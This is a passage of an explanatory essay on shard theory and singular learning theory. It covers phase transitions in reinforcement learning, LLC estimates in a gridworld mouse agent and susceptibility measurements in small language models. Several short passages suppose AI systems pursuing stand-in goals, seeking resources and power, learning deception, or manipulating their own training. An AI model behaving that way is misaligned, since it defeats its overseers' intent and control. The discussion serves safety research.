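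A more ordinary reason for matching formats is that it could make values easier to teach. Suppose human values mostly refer to how people feel, while a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) more naturally values how its input looks. If people reward the transformer for making them happy, it may connect the reward with cheerful text instead of how they feel. It would need much more data to get this right. Baker did not expect this difference to be real, but the mistake is the same as the child's with the red disks in Udell's story.

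kave objected that what Baker seemed to want was good behaviour across a wide range of situations, and that there might be other ways to get it. Baker agreed. His remaining argument concerned agents that change themselves. Suppose someone proves that an AI acts within a small error of a person's utility function, and the AI then starts to modify itself, including its values. The error can compound with each modification. An AI with the same values in the same format might instead revise them as the person would, provided it also shares the values that people use when deciding what to value. Baker called these meta-values and expected them to be made of the same stuff as ordinary values.

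The plan would require researchers to predict which algorithms a training setup will produce, find a setup that would produce the algorithms they want, and understand the human algorithms well enough to compare them with the network's. Baker was most hopeful about predicting the algorithms, because that was already the goal of developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms in a network during training. The comparison would depend on progress in emulating brains. Still, he gave an 80–95% probability that SLT would usefully explain something about brains if it usefully explained neural networks. He advised kave to ask again in six months, since people excited about a theory like to use it to explain lots of things.

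### A bet on blurred images

Baker's first experiment after the proposal was about critical periods and did not involve reward or values. Critical periods are early stretches of life, found in many animals, in which experience has lasting effects. A cataract in infancy, for example, can permanently weaken an eye. In 2019, Achille and colleagues imitated this by training image classifiers on blurred pictures for a number of epochs (passes through the training data) and then on sharp ones. If the switch came too late, the network never became as accurate as one trained only on sharp pictures.

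*Epoch wise critical periods and singular learning theory* (2023) contains Baker's explanation of critical periods. One phase might suit blurred pictures and another sharp ones. SGD moves through parameter space with some randomness, which acts like temperature. The network can cross between phases while the temperature is high but gets stuck when it is low. Baker assumed that more epochs lower the temperature, so the critical period ends when crossing becomes too hard. Smaller batches make the steps noisier, so they should keep the temperature up for longer and make the critical period end later.

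Baker's intuition suggested the opposite, that everything should happen sooner, because smaller batches mean more updates per epoch. In their published discussion of the experiment, kave and Baker bet ten dollars on the outcome, with Baker betting against his own theory. He trained with batches of 64 pictures instead of 128. The accuracy curve leveled off between epochs 120 and 160 instead of between epochs 80 and 100, so Baker lost the bet and paid the ten dollars.

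Baker made this prediction in advance and against his own intuition. The rest of the evidence is weaker. A first attempt with batches of 64 showed little sign of a transition, and Baker discarded it because he had changed the settings while trying to speed up the code. The shift was less clear with batches of 256. The LLC estimate was only loosely informative about when the critical period ended. Baker had also corrected an error in his derivation that reversed the direction in which the LLC should move, so its agreement with the theory is weaker evidence than the bet. Finally, a two-phase account suggests a sharp divide between switching in time and switching too late, but accuracy declined smoothly. Baker suggested that there may be many phases in between.

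Shard theory needs to explain order effects like this, because its definition of a shard refers to the network's history. The free energy formula can't explain them alone, because it depends on how many examples the learner has seen but not on their order. Baker had to add an assumption about how SGD gets stuck, and his prediction depended mostly on that assumption.

### One jump in the maze

Baker then turned to agents that learn from reward. In 2024 he asked for a year's funding on Manifund, a website where people can donate to research projects, and described his findings so far. He had started with the maze environment that Langosco and colleagues used, and had planned to watch an agent acquire its values during training, which Mini and colleagues had not done.

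The experiment did not work out. Reward rose once, very suddenly, and the changes in the agent's algorithm during that rise were too subtle to suggest hypotheses. Baker had promised a conference paper in an earlier funding proposal, but he decided the results were too simple for one. He partly blamed the tools. The network was more complex than the task required, the code was hard to work with, and training took so long that he could not check whether the few patterns he saw would recur in other runs. He also thought he had stuck with uninformative methods for too long.

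The maze seems a promising place to apply SLT because a sudden rise in reward looks like a dynamical transition. However, the finished networks of Mini and colleagues had at least two tendencies, towards the cheese and towards the corner. If both formed during the same jump in reward, we cannot tell from the reward curve when either began. Baker does not report whether they formed separately or, if so, which came first.

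### Many plants, then one

For his next attempt, Baker chose Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. It runs fast, and changes in the agent's strategy are easy to see. The agent earns a reward the first time it unlocks each achievement, such as placing a plant. He used small recurrent networks, which carry some memory from one step to the next.

Baker observed that once the agent had worked out how to place a plant, it placed many in the following episodes. The number then gradually fell to one, which is optimal. He described this as one case of a consistent pattern in which an agent, after first reaching a rewarding state, suddenly carries out the associated actions in an enormous range of contexts. The range then shrinks as the agent learns what in particular leads to the reward. Baker linked this to shard theory, writing that these are the contexts in which certain shards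 are activated.

This comes closer to watching a shard form than anything in the maze study. It also agrees with the part of Udell's story in which the useless twitches fade. But Udell's lollipop shard then acquires more triggers, while Baker's agents mostly narrowed theirs. A theory of how shards develop would have to predict when each happens.

The evidence is thin, however. Baker described the pattern in words, without plots, counts of plants or the number of training runs, and did not explain how he measured the range of contexts. The number of plants is not a good substitute, because an agent could place twenty of them by acting in twenty kinds of situation or by repeating itself in one. To tell these apart, one could take a fixed set of game situations, calculate the probability that the agent places a plant in each, and repeat this at many points during training. The surplus plants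 could also be explained without shard theory, if the agent has learned that planting is rewarded but not yet that it is rewarded only once.

Baker suggested that a fast process creates many variants of a behaviour whenever the agent finds a new source of reward, and a slow process then prunes them. The Craftax observation does not involve SLT, and he reported no LLC estimates. He hoped to build simple models of these processes first and later connect them with SLT or other mathematics, such as the theory of complex systems. If a shard forms in a phase transition, the sudden growth would be the obvious place to look for the transition. The slow pruning fits less well, although the behaviour comes to depend on the right context during that stage.

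Baker planned to submit the Craftax work to AAAI, a large AI conference, in August 2024. He presented the project on LessWrong that July, in *What and Why: Developmental Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning*. It is unclear whether a paper followed. Baker's Manifund account lists no grant for the project, though he may have had other funding.

Others have since worked on parts of the problem. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a larger Craftax agent, with five million parameters, in which small sets of weights determine which rewards the agent pursues. It may therefore be possible to locate a goal in such an agent, which Baker could not do by counting behaviours. *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability* is a research agenda for modelling how an AI's motivations and goals change over training, which is close to what Baker had in mind.

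### Baker's doubts

Baker raised several objections to his own plan. He did not expect SLT to keep working once a model can reflect on its values and manipulate its own training, and he told kave that he would not trust any theory to predict what goes wrong when an AI modifies itself. Any guarantee would therefore have to start early in training and hold through everything that comes later. He also worried about changes in how a model understands the world, as in the case of the souls. Researchers seem to have made little progress on either problem within SLT.

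Other doubts were about how much SLT could explain so far. The theory works less well when no setting of the parameters can reproduce the process that generated the data, which must be true of any model of the real world. It also described what happens as data accumulates but did not explain the training process well, and it still does not. Researchers have made more progress on relating SLT to the internals of networks, partly through the susceptibilities that Baker helped to introduce.

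In 2023, Baker and kave agreed that a theory of values could not be developed until singular learning theory was extended to reinforcement learning. Baker guessed that regret would replace loss, and that an agent's regret would fall during training while its learning coefficient rose. Elliott and colleagues published such an extension in 2026, based on the geometry of regret.

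## The proposal that a shard forms in a phase transition

At birth, Udell's child has no lollipop shard, and some time later it has one. If the shard forms at an identifiable time, a phase transition is an obvious candidate, because behaviour changes quickly during a transition and stays much the same before and after it. The best evidence that learning from reward can involve phase transitions comes from Elliott and colleagues, most of whom work at Timaeus, a research organisation that applies SLT to AI safety. They proved a free energy formula for agents that learn from reward, then looked for transitions in a small agent. They study reinforcement learning in general, and connecting their phases to shards is an interpretation.

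### Regret in place of loss

SLT's posterior depends on the probability that a parameter setting assigns to the data, and a reward is not a probability. Elliott and colleagues convert rewards into probabilities with a rule from control theory, in which probability falls exponentially with cost. Each data point is a trajectory, the full record of one episode. Its cost g(τ) is the best expected return from the episode's starting state minus the return the agent got. An episode whose return is 0.3 below the best expected return contributes a factor of e^(−0.3), about 0.74.

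The data also depend on the learner. An image classifier sees the same pictures whatever its weights are, but an agent that always walks left collects only records of walking left. To judge a candidate policy w from episodes that other policies produced, Elliott and colleagues reweight the episodes:

Gₙ(w) = (1/n) · Σ [q_w(τᵢ) / qᵢ(τᵢ)] · g(τᵢ)

Here q_w(τᵢ) is the probability of the trajectory under the candidate, and qᵢ(τᵢ) is its probability under the policy that produced it. If the candidate is twice as likely to produce an episode, that episode counts double. On average, Gₙ(w) equals the candidate's true regret G(w). Nobody needs to know how the environment works to calculate it, because the environment's contribution is the same above and below the line and cancels. The posterior weight of w is then proportional to

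φ(w) · exp(−n·Gₙ(w))

which is the earlier posterior with regret instead of loss. For a region around a solution w₀, Elliott and colleagues prove that to leading order

F ≈ n·Gₙ(w₀) + λ·log n

where λ is the LLC of the regret landscape.

The proof requires that no possible episode has a return higher than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds in a maze where every move has a fixed effect and the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails in many games of chance. If the best policy wins a coin-flip game half the time, its expected return is 0.5, but a winning episode has a return of 1, so its regret is −0.5. The January version of the paper had a weaker condition. Edmund Lau found an error in it, and the November revision has the stricter one. Extending the theorem to environments that involve chance is an open problem.

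At solutions that are only locally optimal, the formula needs a further condition. The variance in the comparison between the solution and a nearby policy must be at most a constant times their difference in regret. Elliott and colleagues prove that this holds for globally optimal policies and say that it needs checking for other policies. This matters for the shard proposal because a policy that has learned to go to the corner but not yet to the cheese is at best a local optimum.

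### The critical number of trajectories

Take a simple solution with regret G₁ and LLC λ₁, and a more complex one with lower regret G₂ and higher LLC λ₂. Subtracting their free energies gives

F₁ − F₂ ≈ n·(G₁ − G₂) − (λ₂ − λ₁)·log n

While this is negative, the simple solution holds more of the posterior. The two are equal at a critical number of trajectories n*, which satisfies

n* / log n* = (λ₂ − λ₁) / (G₁ − G₂)

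In the experiment below, the mean LLC estimates for the first two phases are 28.4 and 126.2. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap in regret is 0.05. The right-hand side is then 97.8 / 0.05 = 1,956, and n* is about 19,300. (The equation has another solution just above n = 1, but the formula only applies for large n.) The change is abrupt relative to n*. A hundred trajectories before the crossing, the simple policy has about 90 times as much of the posterior as the complex one, and a hundred trajectories after it, the complex policy has about 90 times as much as the simple one. Halving the regret gap moves the crossing to about 41,600.

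In their dialogue, kave and Garrett Baker explain why such a transition should raise the LLC. If another phase had a lower LLC and no higher loss, the posterior would already be there. So with more data, the posterior can only move to a phase that is more accurate and more complex.

Udell expected stand-ins for reward, such as red disks for sugar, because credit assignment is crude. The free energy formula gives shard theory a separate reason to expect them. A policy built on a stand-in can hold most of the posterior as long as the better policy's extra complexity exceeds (n / log n) times its reduction in regret. Elliott and colleagues make this argument about goal misgeneralization, where the stand-in is the corner and the intended goal is the cheese. They add a speculative case about power. For an agent trained in many environments, gathering resources everywhere might be simpler to represent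 than a tailored strategy for each environment, and the posterior could concentrate on the resource-gathering policy even if its regret is higher.

### A mouse in an open grid

Elliott and colleagues looked for transitions in actual training, using a simpler version of the mazes that Mini and colleagues studied. The grid is 13 by 13 squares, with walls only along the border, so a mouse can move freely in the 11 by 11 squares inside. Reaching the cheese ends the episode and gives a reward of 1, discounted by a factor γ for each step after the first. With γ = 0.98, reaching the cheese in eleven steps gives a reward of about 0.82.

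The cheese can be anywhere in a fraction α of the levels, and in the rest it is in the top-left corner. The main experiment used α = 0.6, so the cheese was in the corner in about 40% of levels. (The caption of the paper's main figure gives about a third, which does not fit α = 0.6.) The network has 15 convolutional layers and, going by the layer sizes, nearly 200,000 parameters. It learned by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes actions more probable in proportion to the reward that followed them. Among training methods, this is about the closest match to Pope and Turner's reinforcement events.

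The agent's regret stayed nearly constant for long periods, with short drops between them. Elliott and colleagues trained 25 networks from different random seeds and estimated the LLC at several points in each phase. The regrets in the last column are for ideal versions of the three policies. They were calculated from the policies' descriptions and are not reported in the paper.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate (standard deviation) | Approximate regret |
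|---|---|---|---|
| First | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it and the cheese are | 28.4 (5.7) | 0.51 |
| Middle | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese when it can do so on the way | 126.2 (47.0) | 0.37 |
| Last | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 (85.2) | 0 |

Regret falls in steps while the LLC rises in steps, as the theory predicts. The spreads are wide, especially in the middle phase, but the means are far apart.

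Elliott and colleagues tested whether the LLC estimate merely tracks regret. Using the 23 runs in which they detected all three phases, they rejected a linear relation between the two across the phases (p ≈ 0.0001). The overall size of the weights doesn't explain the steps in the estimate either, since it rose steadily throughout training. Another check used only levels with the cheese in the corner, where the middle and last policies are both perfect and so have the same regret. The LLC estimate still often spiked, or changed its slope, when the network moved from one policy to the other. These estimates were much noisier, but they suggest that the LLC can reflect a change in how the network computes a route even when the route is just as good.

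### What the gridworld does not confirm

Elliott and colleagues chose α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 because these settings gave the largest proportion of runs with two transitions. At γ = 0.99, with α at 0.6 or 0.7, they never observed the middle phase, and the agents went directly from the first policy to the last. With α = 0.7 and γ = 0.98, only some runs skipped it. Agents therefore don't have to learn the middle policy before they reach the last one.

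The posterior might also skip the middle phase. That phase has the lowest free energy at some sample size only if the ratio of LLC gained to regret saved is smaller for the first transition than for the second. With the estimates in the table, the first ratio is 97.8 / 0.14, or about 700, and the second is 202.5 / 0.37, or about 550. On these numbers the last phase overtakes the first before the middle phase does, so a Bayesian learner would go straight from wandering up and left to finding the cheese. The linearity test supports this, with a larger rise in LLC per unit of return in the first transition than in the second. Elliott and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and it may reflect errors in the estimates more than the behavior of the posterior. Still, it means that the plateau at the middle policy is not straightforward evidence for a Bayesian phase there.

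The absolute values in particular may be unreliable. With the settings that Elliott and colleagues report, the LLC estimate is 1,000 times the average rise in regret as the sampler moves away from the trained network. An estimate of 328.7 therefore means that regret rose by about 0.33 on average, almost as much as the whole difference between the last policy and the middle one. The true LLC is defined in the limit as the permitted rise goes to zero, whereas a sampler that loses over a third of the agent's return is measuring something on a much larger scale. The order of the three phases could still be correct, but the ratios in the last paragraph might not be.

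The critical number is no guide to timing in SGD. Elliott and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of updates before the agent leaves the first phase for the middle one:

updates ≈ −180 + 688·α + 15.1 / (1 − γ)

The fitted formula was accurate to within about 9%. For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 it gives about 990 updates of 9,600 simulated trajectories each, or about 9.5 million trajectories. That is far more than the 19,300 obtained from the invented gap of 0.05, or the roughly 6,000 that the calculated gap of 0.14 would give. A larger α should increase the incentive to leave the first phase, as Elliott and colleagues point out, and so lower the critical number, but in the fitted formula it delays the transition. They describe the relation between the posterior and SGD as an open problem.

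The LLC also fell during the last phase in every run, while the policy and its regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as SGD settling into a simpler representation of the same policy, which the free energy formula favours. This makes it harder to identify shards from the LLC, because a rise may mark a new way of behaving, but a fall can come from a reorganisation that leaves behaviour unchanged.

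### Is a phase a shard?

The middle policy seems to combine two influences. The mouse goes to the top-left corner even when the cheese is in the lower right, and it goes through the cheese when the cheese is between it and the corner. A shard theorist would probably see a corner shard that is active nearly everywhere and a cheese shard that is active only when the cheese is above or to the left. If both shards exist in the same network, one would want to measure each separately. But the theory treats the middle phase as one policy with one regret and one LLC, and the formula does not divide 126.2 into a part for the corner and a part for the cheese.

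One could also describe the same behaviour as a single rule: never go right or down, and when level with the cheese or directly below it, go straight to it. When the cheese can be anywhere, this rule finds it in about 29% of levels. The two shards would do exactly the same, so choosing between the descriptions requires looking inside the network.

A phase can't be a shard under Pope and Turner's definition, because their shards activate only in certain contexts. A network's phase depends on its weights, which don't change when the mouse enters a new level, so the network stays in the same phase wherever the cheese is. At most, a phase is a state in which certain shards exist.

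A more promising reading is that a shard is what a transition adds. The transition from the first policy to the middle one would add the habit of intercepting cheese on the way, and the next would add going right and down for it. But the number of shards would then depend on which phases the agent passes through. An agent that skips the middle phase would gain one shard and an agent that goes through it would gain two, even though both end up taking shortest paths to the cheese. Pope and Turner might accept that, since their definition already refers to history, but it is unclear what the count would be useful for.

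The proposal also assumes that transitions add things. Elliott and colleagues contrast the usual picture of training, in which later policies refine and extend earlier ones, with one they draw from SLT, in which a transition can replace the underlying algorithm with a different one. Udell's lollipop shard fits the usual picture, because crying joins a chain that already contains reaching. In the gridworld, the last transition could have replaced the corner habit, or left it in place with the cheese overriding it. Behaviour in training can't distinguish these possibilities, because every level contained cheese. An easy test would be to erase the cheese from the image, as Mini and colleagues did in their mazes, and see whether a fully trained mouse drifts to the top left.

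For finer detail, Elliott and colleagues suggest estimating the LLC while varying only some of the weights, for example one layer at a time. Researchers have used this method to watch attention heads take on different roles in language models. In the gridworld, it might show whether one layer changes when the mouse learns to intercept cheese and another changes when the mouse learns to turn back for it. Elliott and colleagues also suggest measuring susceptibilities in reinforcement learning.

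### Are there enough transitions?

Even if the gridworld account is right in every detail, it would help with shards in large networks only if those networks also learn their values in phase transitions that researchers can find. Timaeus grew out of a research programme centred on phase transitions. *Announcing Timaeus* says the strongest criticism its founders knew of was that such transitions exist but "it is not yet clear how common they are", or whether they are a good target for alignment work.

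One reader thought that this conceded too little, and asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur at all in networks larger than toy models. Plenty of larger networks have S-shaped loss curves, but an S-shape has simpler explanations. Suppose a skill needs two parts, and its strength is the product *a·b*. While *b* is near zero, improving *a* barely helps, and vice versa. Both grow slowly at first and then speed each other up, so the loss stays flat and then drops, without any competition between simple and complex solutions. The reader suspected that this happens with induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a repeated sequence by looking back to its earlier occurrence. The reader thought the same explanation covered the stages in the three-million-parameter language models that Murfet described on AXRP, since a model has to be able to use word position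 before it can learn common phrases.

Murfet replied by separating the two kinds of transition. In the passage that kave and Garrett Baker quote, he said he knew of no agreed formal definition of a dynamical transition. He used the term to mean that SGD is influenced for a while by one critical point of the loss (a point where the slope is zero) and later by another. The two-part skill does go through a dynamical transition in this sense. For large enough samples, whether a Bayesian transition underlies it depends mainly on whether the LLC is higher after the drop than before, which researchers can estimate. Murfet granted that nobody had established Bayesian transitions in networks other than toy ones, though he was reasonably confident that they exist.

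That reply makes the disagreement easier to resolve, but it also weakens the criterion for a phase transition. If a rising LLC and a falling loss are enough, many S-curves will qualify, and we learn less about how they came about by calling them phase transitions.

The critic's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that behaviours that matter for safety are probably spread over a large fraction of the parameters. If so, either no phase transition describes how the network learns them, or a huge number of tiny ones of varying sizes do, and these average out into something messier. Deception in a large model might be learned this way. The objection might also apply to most shards, since Pope and Turner expect a great many of them and ordinary situations overlap.

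A researcher on the programme answered that transitions probably come in a range of sizes. Induction heads would be near the large end and single features near the small end, as when the toy network of Chen and colleagues starts to represent a sixth input. The large ones are the easiest to find, so the field would start there and move to smaller ones as its methods improved. The same researcher said the plan could fail if there were a few large transitions, then a gap in size, and everything relevant to alignment fell below the gap, where transitions are too small to be practical to study. Another reviewer, who broadly supported the programme, would have given phase transitions less prominence from the start. SLT might explain how networks generalise whether or not learning is abrupt, and the reviewer thought this would be the more important result.

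The programme has made one successful prediction that does not obviously follow from the two-part explanation. In mid-2023, before the relevant experiments, one of its researchers used the free energy formula to predict stages in which the loss stays about constant while the LLC falls. The group later found one such stage in its small language models and two in transformers trained on regression problems. The late fall of the LLC in the gridworld looks like another instance. However, the researcher predicted only this type of stage, not when it would happen or what the network would do differently afterwards.

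### Abrupt parts and smooth wholes

Evidence since 2025 supports Murfet's speculation that smooth training curves hide many small transitions. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) developed a method for finding these transitions. At a series of checkpoints, they find the directions in parameter space along which the loss has the highest curvature. They then divide each example's change in loss among these directions. Each direction's share is roughly the slope of the example's loss along it multiplied by how far training moved the weights along it, with a correction for curvature. Finally, they cluster examples whose loss changes at similar times along the same direction.

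They tried this on a model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves of individual examples separated the digit positions. Clustering the decomposed curves also picked out the skill of carrying a digit, which was not visible in the ordinary curves. The method also found interpretable clusters in a model of English text.

This is closer to a shard than a phase is, although Kangaslahti and colleagues do not make the comparison. Each cluster pairs a kind of context (the examples that share a change) with a direction in the weights, and a network can have many clusters. But nothing connects the clusters to steering or reward, since carrying a digit isn't a value. The formal definition of a breakthrough also has a weakness. It defines a breakthrough as the time at which an example's loss curve accelerates most, and every curve has such a time, even a gentle one.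 The definition therefore gives the time of a change without showing that the change was abrupt, so a critic who expects diffuse learning can accept the clusters and still doubt the transitions.

A sudden change in performance can also come from gradual changes inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of networks, describes experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many attention heads gradually became more induction-like. The heads' contributions were mostly additive, and together they produced the sharp change in performance. Something similar happens in grokking, where a network memorises its training examples early and, after a long plateau, suddenly starts to get new ones right. In networks that learn clock arithmetic, the circuit for the general solution grows gradually throughout the plateau. Performance on new examples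 jumps once that circuit dominates and the network discards what it had memorised.

So whether a behaviour appears gradually or suddenly is little evidence of how its parts formed. This makes it hard to date a shard, because Pope and Turner's shards have parts. The subshards for crying and reaching might each grow slowly while the child's pursuit of lollipops appears suddenly. A researcher who dated the shard by behaviour would then get one date, while one who dated it by the circuits would get a range.

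Some abrupt changes in large networks are real. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, all-or-nothing scoring, such as counting an answer as correct only if every digit is right, explains some of the sudden new abilities in language models, as sceptics had argued, but researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures, in the losses of single examples and in internal representations. It is less clear whether those changes are phase transitions in SLT's sense, and for values in particular there is almost no evidence.

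The review is less positive about the LLC. LLC estimates do change at points that coincide with known events in training, such as the formation of induction heads, but researchers have mostly matched the two after training had finished. Nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it occurred. Other methods have had some success at prediction. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task, which makes the ability to do it appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. They could then predict, from the small models alone, whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

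## The proposal that a shard is a part that responds to particular data

A phase cannot be a shard, because it does not change with context. The susceptibility, a newer measurement from SLT, comes closer to capturing what a shard is. It measures how a chosen part of a trained network responds to a slight change in the mix of data. Baker, Wang and colleagues introduced it for small language models in *Structural Inference* (2025), and other researchers have since measured it in an agent that learns from reward. None of them use it to define shards, so the proposal in this form is an interpretation of their work.

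### Adding a little new data

Physicists learn about the inside of a magnet by applying a weak magnetic field and measuring how much the magnetisation changes. Baker and colleagues treat a trained network in a similar way, with the data in place of the field. Let q be the training data and q′ some other data, such as computer code. The mixture

q_h = (1 − h)·q + h·q′

contains a share h of the other data. Increasing h changes the loss, which changes the posterior, which changes the posterior average of any quantity φ that depends on the weights. The susceptibility of φ is the rate of this last change when h is zero:

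χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh

The angle brackets stand for the posterior average. As before, n is the number of examples, and the factor β sets how concentrated the posterior is.

Nobody has to retrain the network to find this number. Baker and colleagues prove that

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where ΔL is the loss on the other data minus the loss on the training data, and the covariance is over the original posterior. To estimate it, they let the weights wander around their trained values, much as in estimating the LLC, and record whether φ and ΔL rise and fall together.

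They define φ for one component, a chosen subset of the weights such as an attention head. It is the rise in loss when the component's weights move while all the other weights stay at their trained values. The average of this φ, multiplied by nβ, estimates the LLC for that component alone. The component's susceptibility is therefore roughly the rate at which its complexity changes as the data shifts.

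### A model with two weights

A toy example shows what we can and cannot learn from the number. The model has two weights, a loss of (v₁² + v₂²)/2, and nβ equal to 10. With a flat prior, the posterior for each weight is a bell curve with variance 1/10. To keep the arithmetic simple, we let both weights move freely and define φ for each weight as its share of the loss, v₁²/2 or v₂²/2. The posterior average of each φ is 0.05.

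Suppose the new data adds h·v₁²/2 to the loss. The average of v₁²/2 becomes 0.05/(1 + h), which at first falls by 0.05 per unit of h. Dividing by nβ gives a susceptibility of −0.005 for the first weight. The covariance formula gives the same answer, since the variance of v₁²/2 is 0.005. The second weight's average does not change, so its susceptibility is 0 and only the first weight responds to the new data.

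Now suppose the new data adds h·(v₁ + v₂)²/4 instead. Both weights have a susceptibility of −0.0025, so the change seems to affect the whole model equally. But we can also describe the model by two diagonal directions, a = (v₁ + v₂)/√2 and b = (v₁ − v₂)/√2. In these coordinates the original loss is (a² + b²)/2 and the added term is h·a²/2. The susceptibility is −0.005 for a and 0 for b, so the response is again confined to one component. Whether a response is local therefore depends on how we choose the components, even when the model and the data stay the same.

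Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, define a component as one factor in a splitting of the weights, and the mathematics allows many splittings. In practice, researchers use the units that engineers built, such as heads and layers. Elliott and Murfet explain the method with a simulated magnet, a 20×20 grid of spins in which each spin tends to align with its neighbours. A wall of missing spins separates two of three regions. Each spin had a covariance of about 25 to 41 with its own region, but at most about 1 with the region behind the wall. The responses recovered the layout of the grid. However, Elliott and Murfet placed the wall themselves and drew the regions to match it. In a neural network, we don't know where the corresponding boundaries are, or whether they fall between heads.

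A bad choice of component can hide a response completely. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* describes a transformer that learned to predict the motion of colliding particles. The researchers shifted its data towards states with stronger collisions. The response of the attention heads, treated as one component, was positive early in training and turned negative just as the model learned to handle collisions, while the response of the whole network stayed flat. In this case the researchers had a good reason to look at the heads, since only the heads carry information between particles.

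### Expression and suppression

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Instead of mixing in a whole dataset, one can give extra weight to a single token y after a particular preceding text x. The per-token susceptibility of a component C is

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ(x, y) − L)

where ℓ(x, y) is the model's loss on that token and L is its average loss over all the data. The average over a dataset's tokens should match the susceptibility to the dataset as a whole, and in Baker and colleagues' measurements the two had a correlation of 0.958.

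The sign of the susceptibility can also be interpreted. If the disturbances to a head that increase the overall loss also tend to make y less likely after x, the susceptibility is negative. The head's trained weights were presumably helping to predict y, and Baker and colleagues describe the head as expressing y in that context. If the harmful disturbances tend to make y more likely, the susceptibility is positive and the head suppresses y, perhaps because it makes another continuation more likely. They interpret the signs after subtracting each head's average over all tokens, so a head expresses or suppresses a token only relative to its average response.

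The measurements are expensive, because each component needs its own round of sampling with the other weights fixed. Measuring all 384 heads in one saved copy of a model with 1.4 billion parameters cost about $5,000. Baker and colleagues also say that it is poorly understood how the sampler's settings affect the results. Researchers can also use the relation in reverse by choosing data to produce a desired change in structure, as *Patterning* (2026) proposes.

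### Sixteen heads

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with three million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. The model was trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text that includes web pages, code, scientific papers and emails. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and made a table for each layer, with a row for every token in its context and a column for every head. They then found the main patterns using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of columns that accounts for the most variation, then the combination that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on.

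| Pattern in the responses | Variance in layer 0 | Variance in layer 1 | Main contrast between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings and closing brackets against word starts and spaces |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against repeated sequences |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets against a mixture that differs by layer |

The second pattern separates the heads by function, with the five heads of the induction circuit on one side and all the remaining heads on the other. Earlier experiments on this model had identified these five as the heads that together continue repeated sequences. Two of them, the induction heads proper, are in layer 1. The other six heads in layer 1, which researchers call multigram heads, mainly help to predict common phrases. Relative to the rest, the induction circuit expresses repeated sequences and the multigram heads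 suppress them. The same division appeared in all four copies of the model that Baker and colleagues trained from different starting points.

This is good evidence that susceptibilities can pick out a group of heads that work together, although researchers already knew about this group. But in layer 1, the pattern that distinguishes the two kinds of head accounts for only 0.39% of the variance. Almost all the rest is a response that the heads share, which Baker and colleagues interpret as the model having learned where words begin and end.

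Part of the common response may come from the method. The first term in the published formula for the estimate is an average with only the head's weights moving. The second multiplies the head's average rise in loss by the token's average relative loss when every weight in the network moves. This last factor is the same for all heads, so each head's estimate contains the same token-dependent amount, scaled by a positive number. In the toy model, this would give the second weight a response of 0.0025 to the change that involves only the first. The common response also makes the signs harder to interpret. One of the two induction heads moves towards suppression on repeated sequences, even though its function is to continue them. It favours them only in comparison with other heads.

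A head's susceptibility depends on the context as well as the token. In scientific papers, one head in layer 0 has a positive susceptibility to "to" when it is an ordinary English word and a negative one when it is part of a typesetting command, such as the one for an arrow. One of the induction heads has a positive susceptibility to a slash in a web address and a negative one to a slash between alternatives, as in "and/or". A head can therefore push the same output in opposite directions depending on what came before, which is the sort of context-dependence that shard theory requires.

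### 510 clusters

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same model through training. They described each token in context by its 16 susceptibilities, one for each head, and plotted the tokens as a cloud of points, with similar responses close together. After 900 of nearly 50,000 training steps, the cloud was thin and tokens of different types were mixed together. Most of the sorting by type happened between steps 900 and 9,000. The main pattern's share of the variance fell from 98.81% at step 900 to 95.19% at the end of training, so the share left for differences between heads grew about fourfold.

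As the induction circuit formed, repeated sequences separated from the rest of the cloud. A group of spaces and line breaks also separated from the cloud. Wang and colleagues call this group the spacing fin and connect it with a mechanism for counting spaces that nobody had noticed in this model. The overall arrangement was similar in all four copies of the model.

A larger study, *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026), used Pythia-14M, an openly available language model with 14 million parameters. Gordon and colleagues measured the responses to 780,000 tokens in context, removed the response common to all heads, and used an algorithm to look for dense groups. They found 510 clusters. An asterisk that means multiplication falls in different clusters from one that marks italics in formatted text. Different tokens can also share a cluster. One cluster contains "will", "must",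 "should" and "would" after a subject, and another contains letters that serve as variable names after a multiplication sign. When Gordon and colleagues inspected 30 randomly chosen clusters, a single theme described over 90% of the examples in most of them.

They compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into many units, few of which are active at once. Of the 510 clusters, 259 had a matching feature, although the features came from a different model with 70 million parameters. When they repeated the clustering in larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. Larger models presumably distinguish more patterns, so the number probably fell because sampling is harder in them or because of how distances behave when there are more heads. The number of clusters also depends on the algorithm's settings,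 so 510 is not a count of the patterns Pythia-14M has learned.

Gordon and colleagues also have a theory of why such clusters form. In simplified notation, the list of responses to a token y after a text x is

χ(x, y) = Σ s_a(x, y)·χ_a − constant

where the sum runs over patterns a in the data. The number s_a(x, y) measures how far pattern a is responsible for y following x, and it depends only on the data. The list χ_a measures how strongly each component responds to that pattern, and it depends on the model. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their responses will be similar too. The reverse can fail, because two tokens also get similar responses if the model has not learned the pattern that distinguishes them.

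### Shards as shared responses

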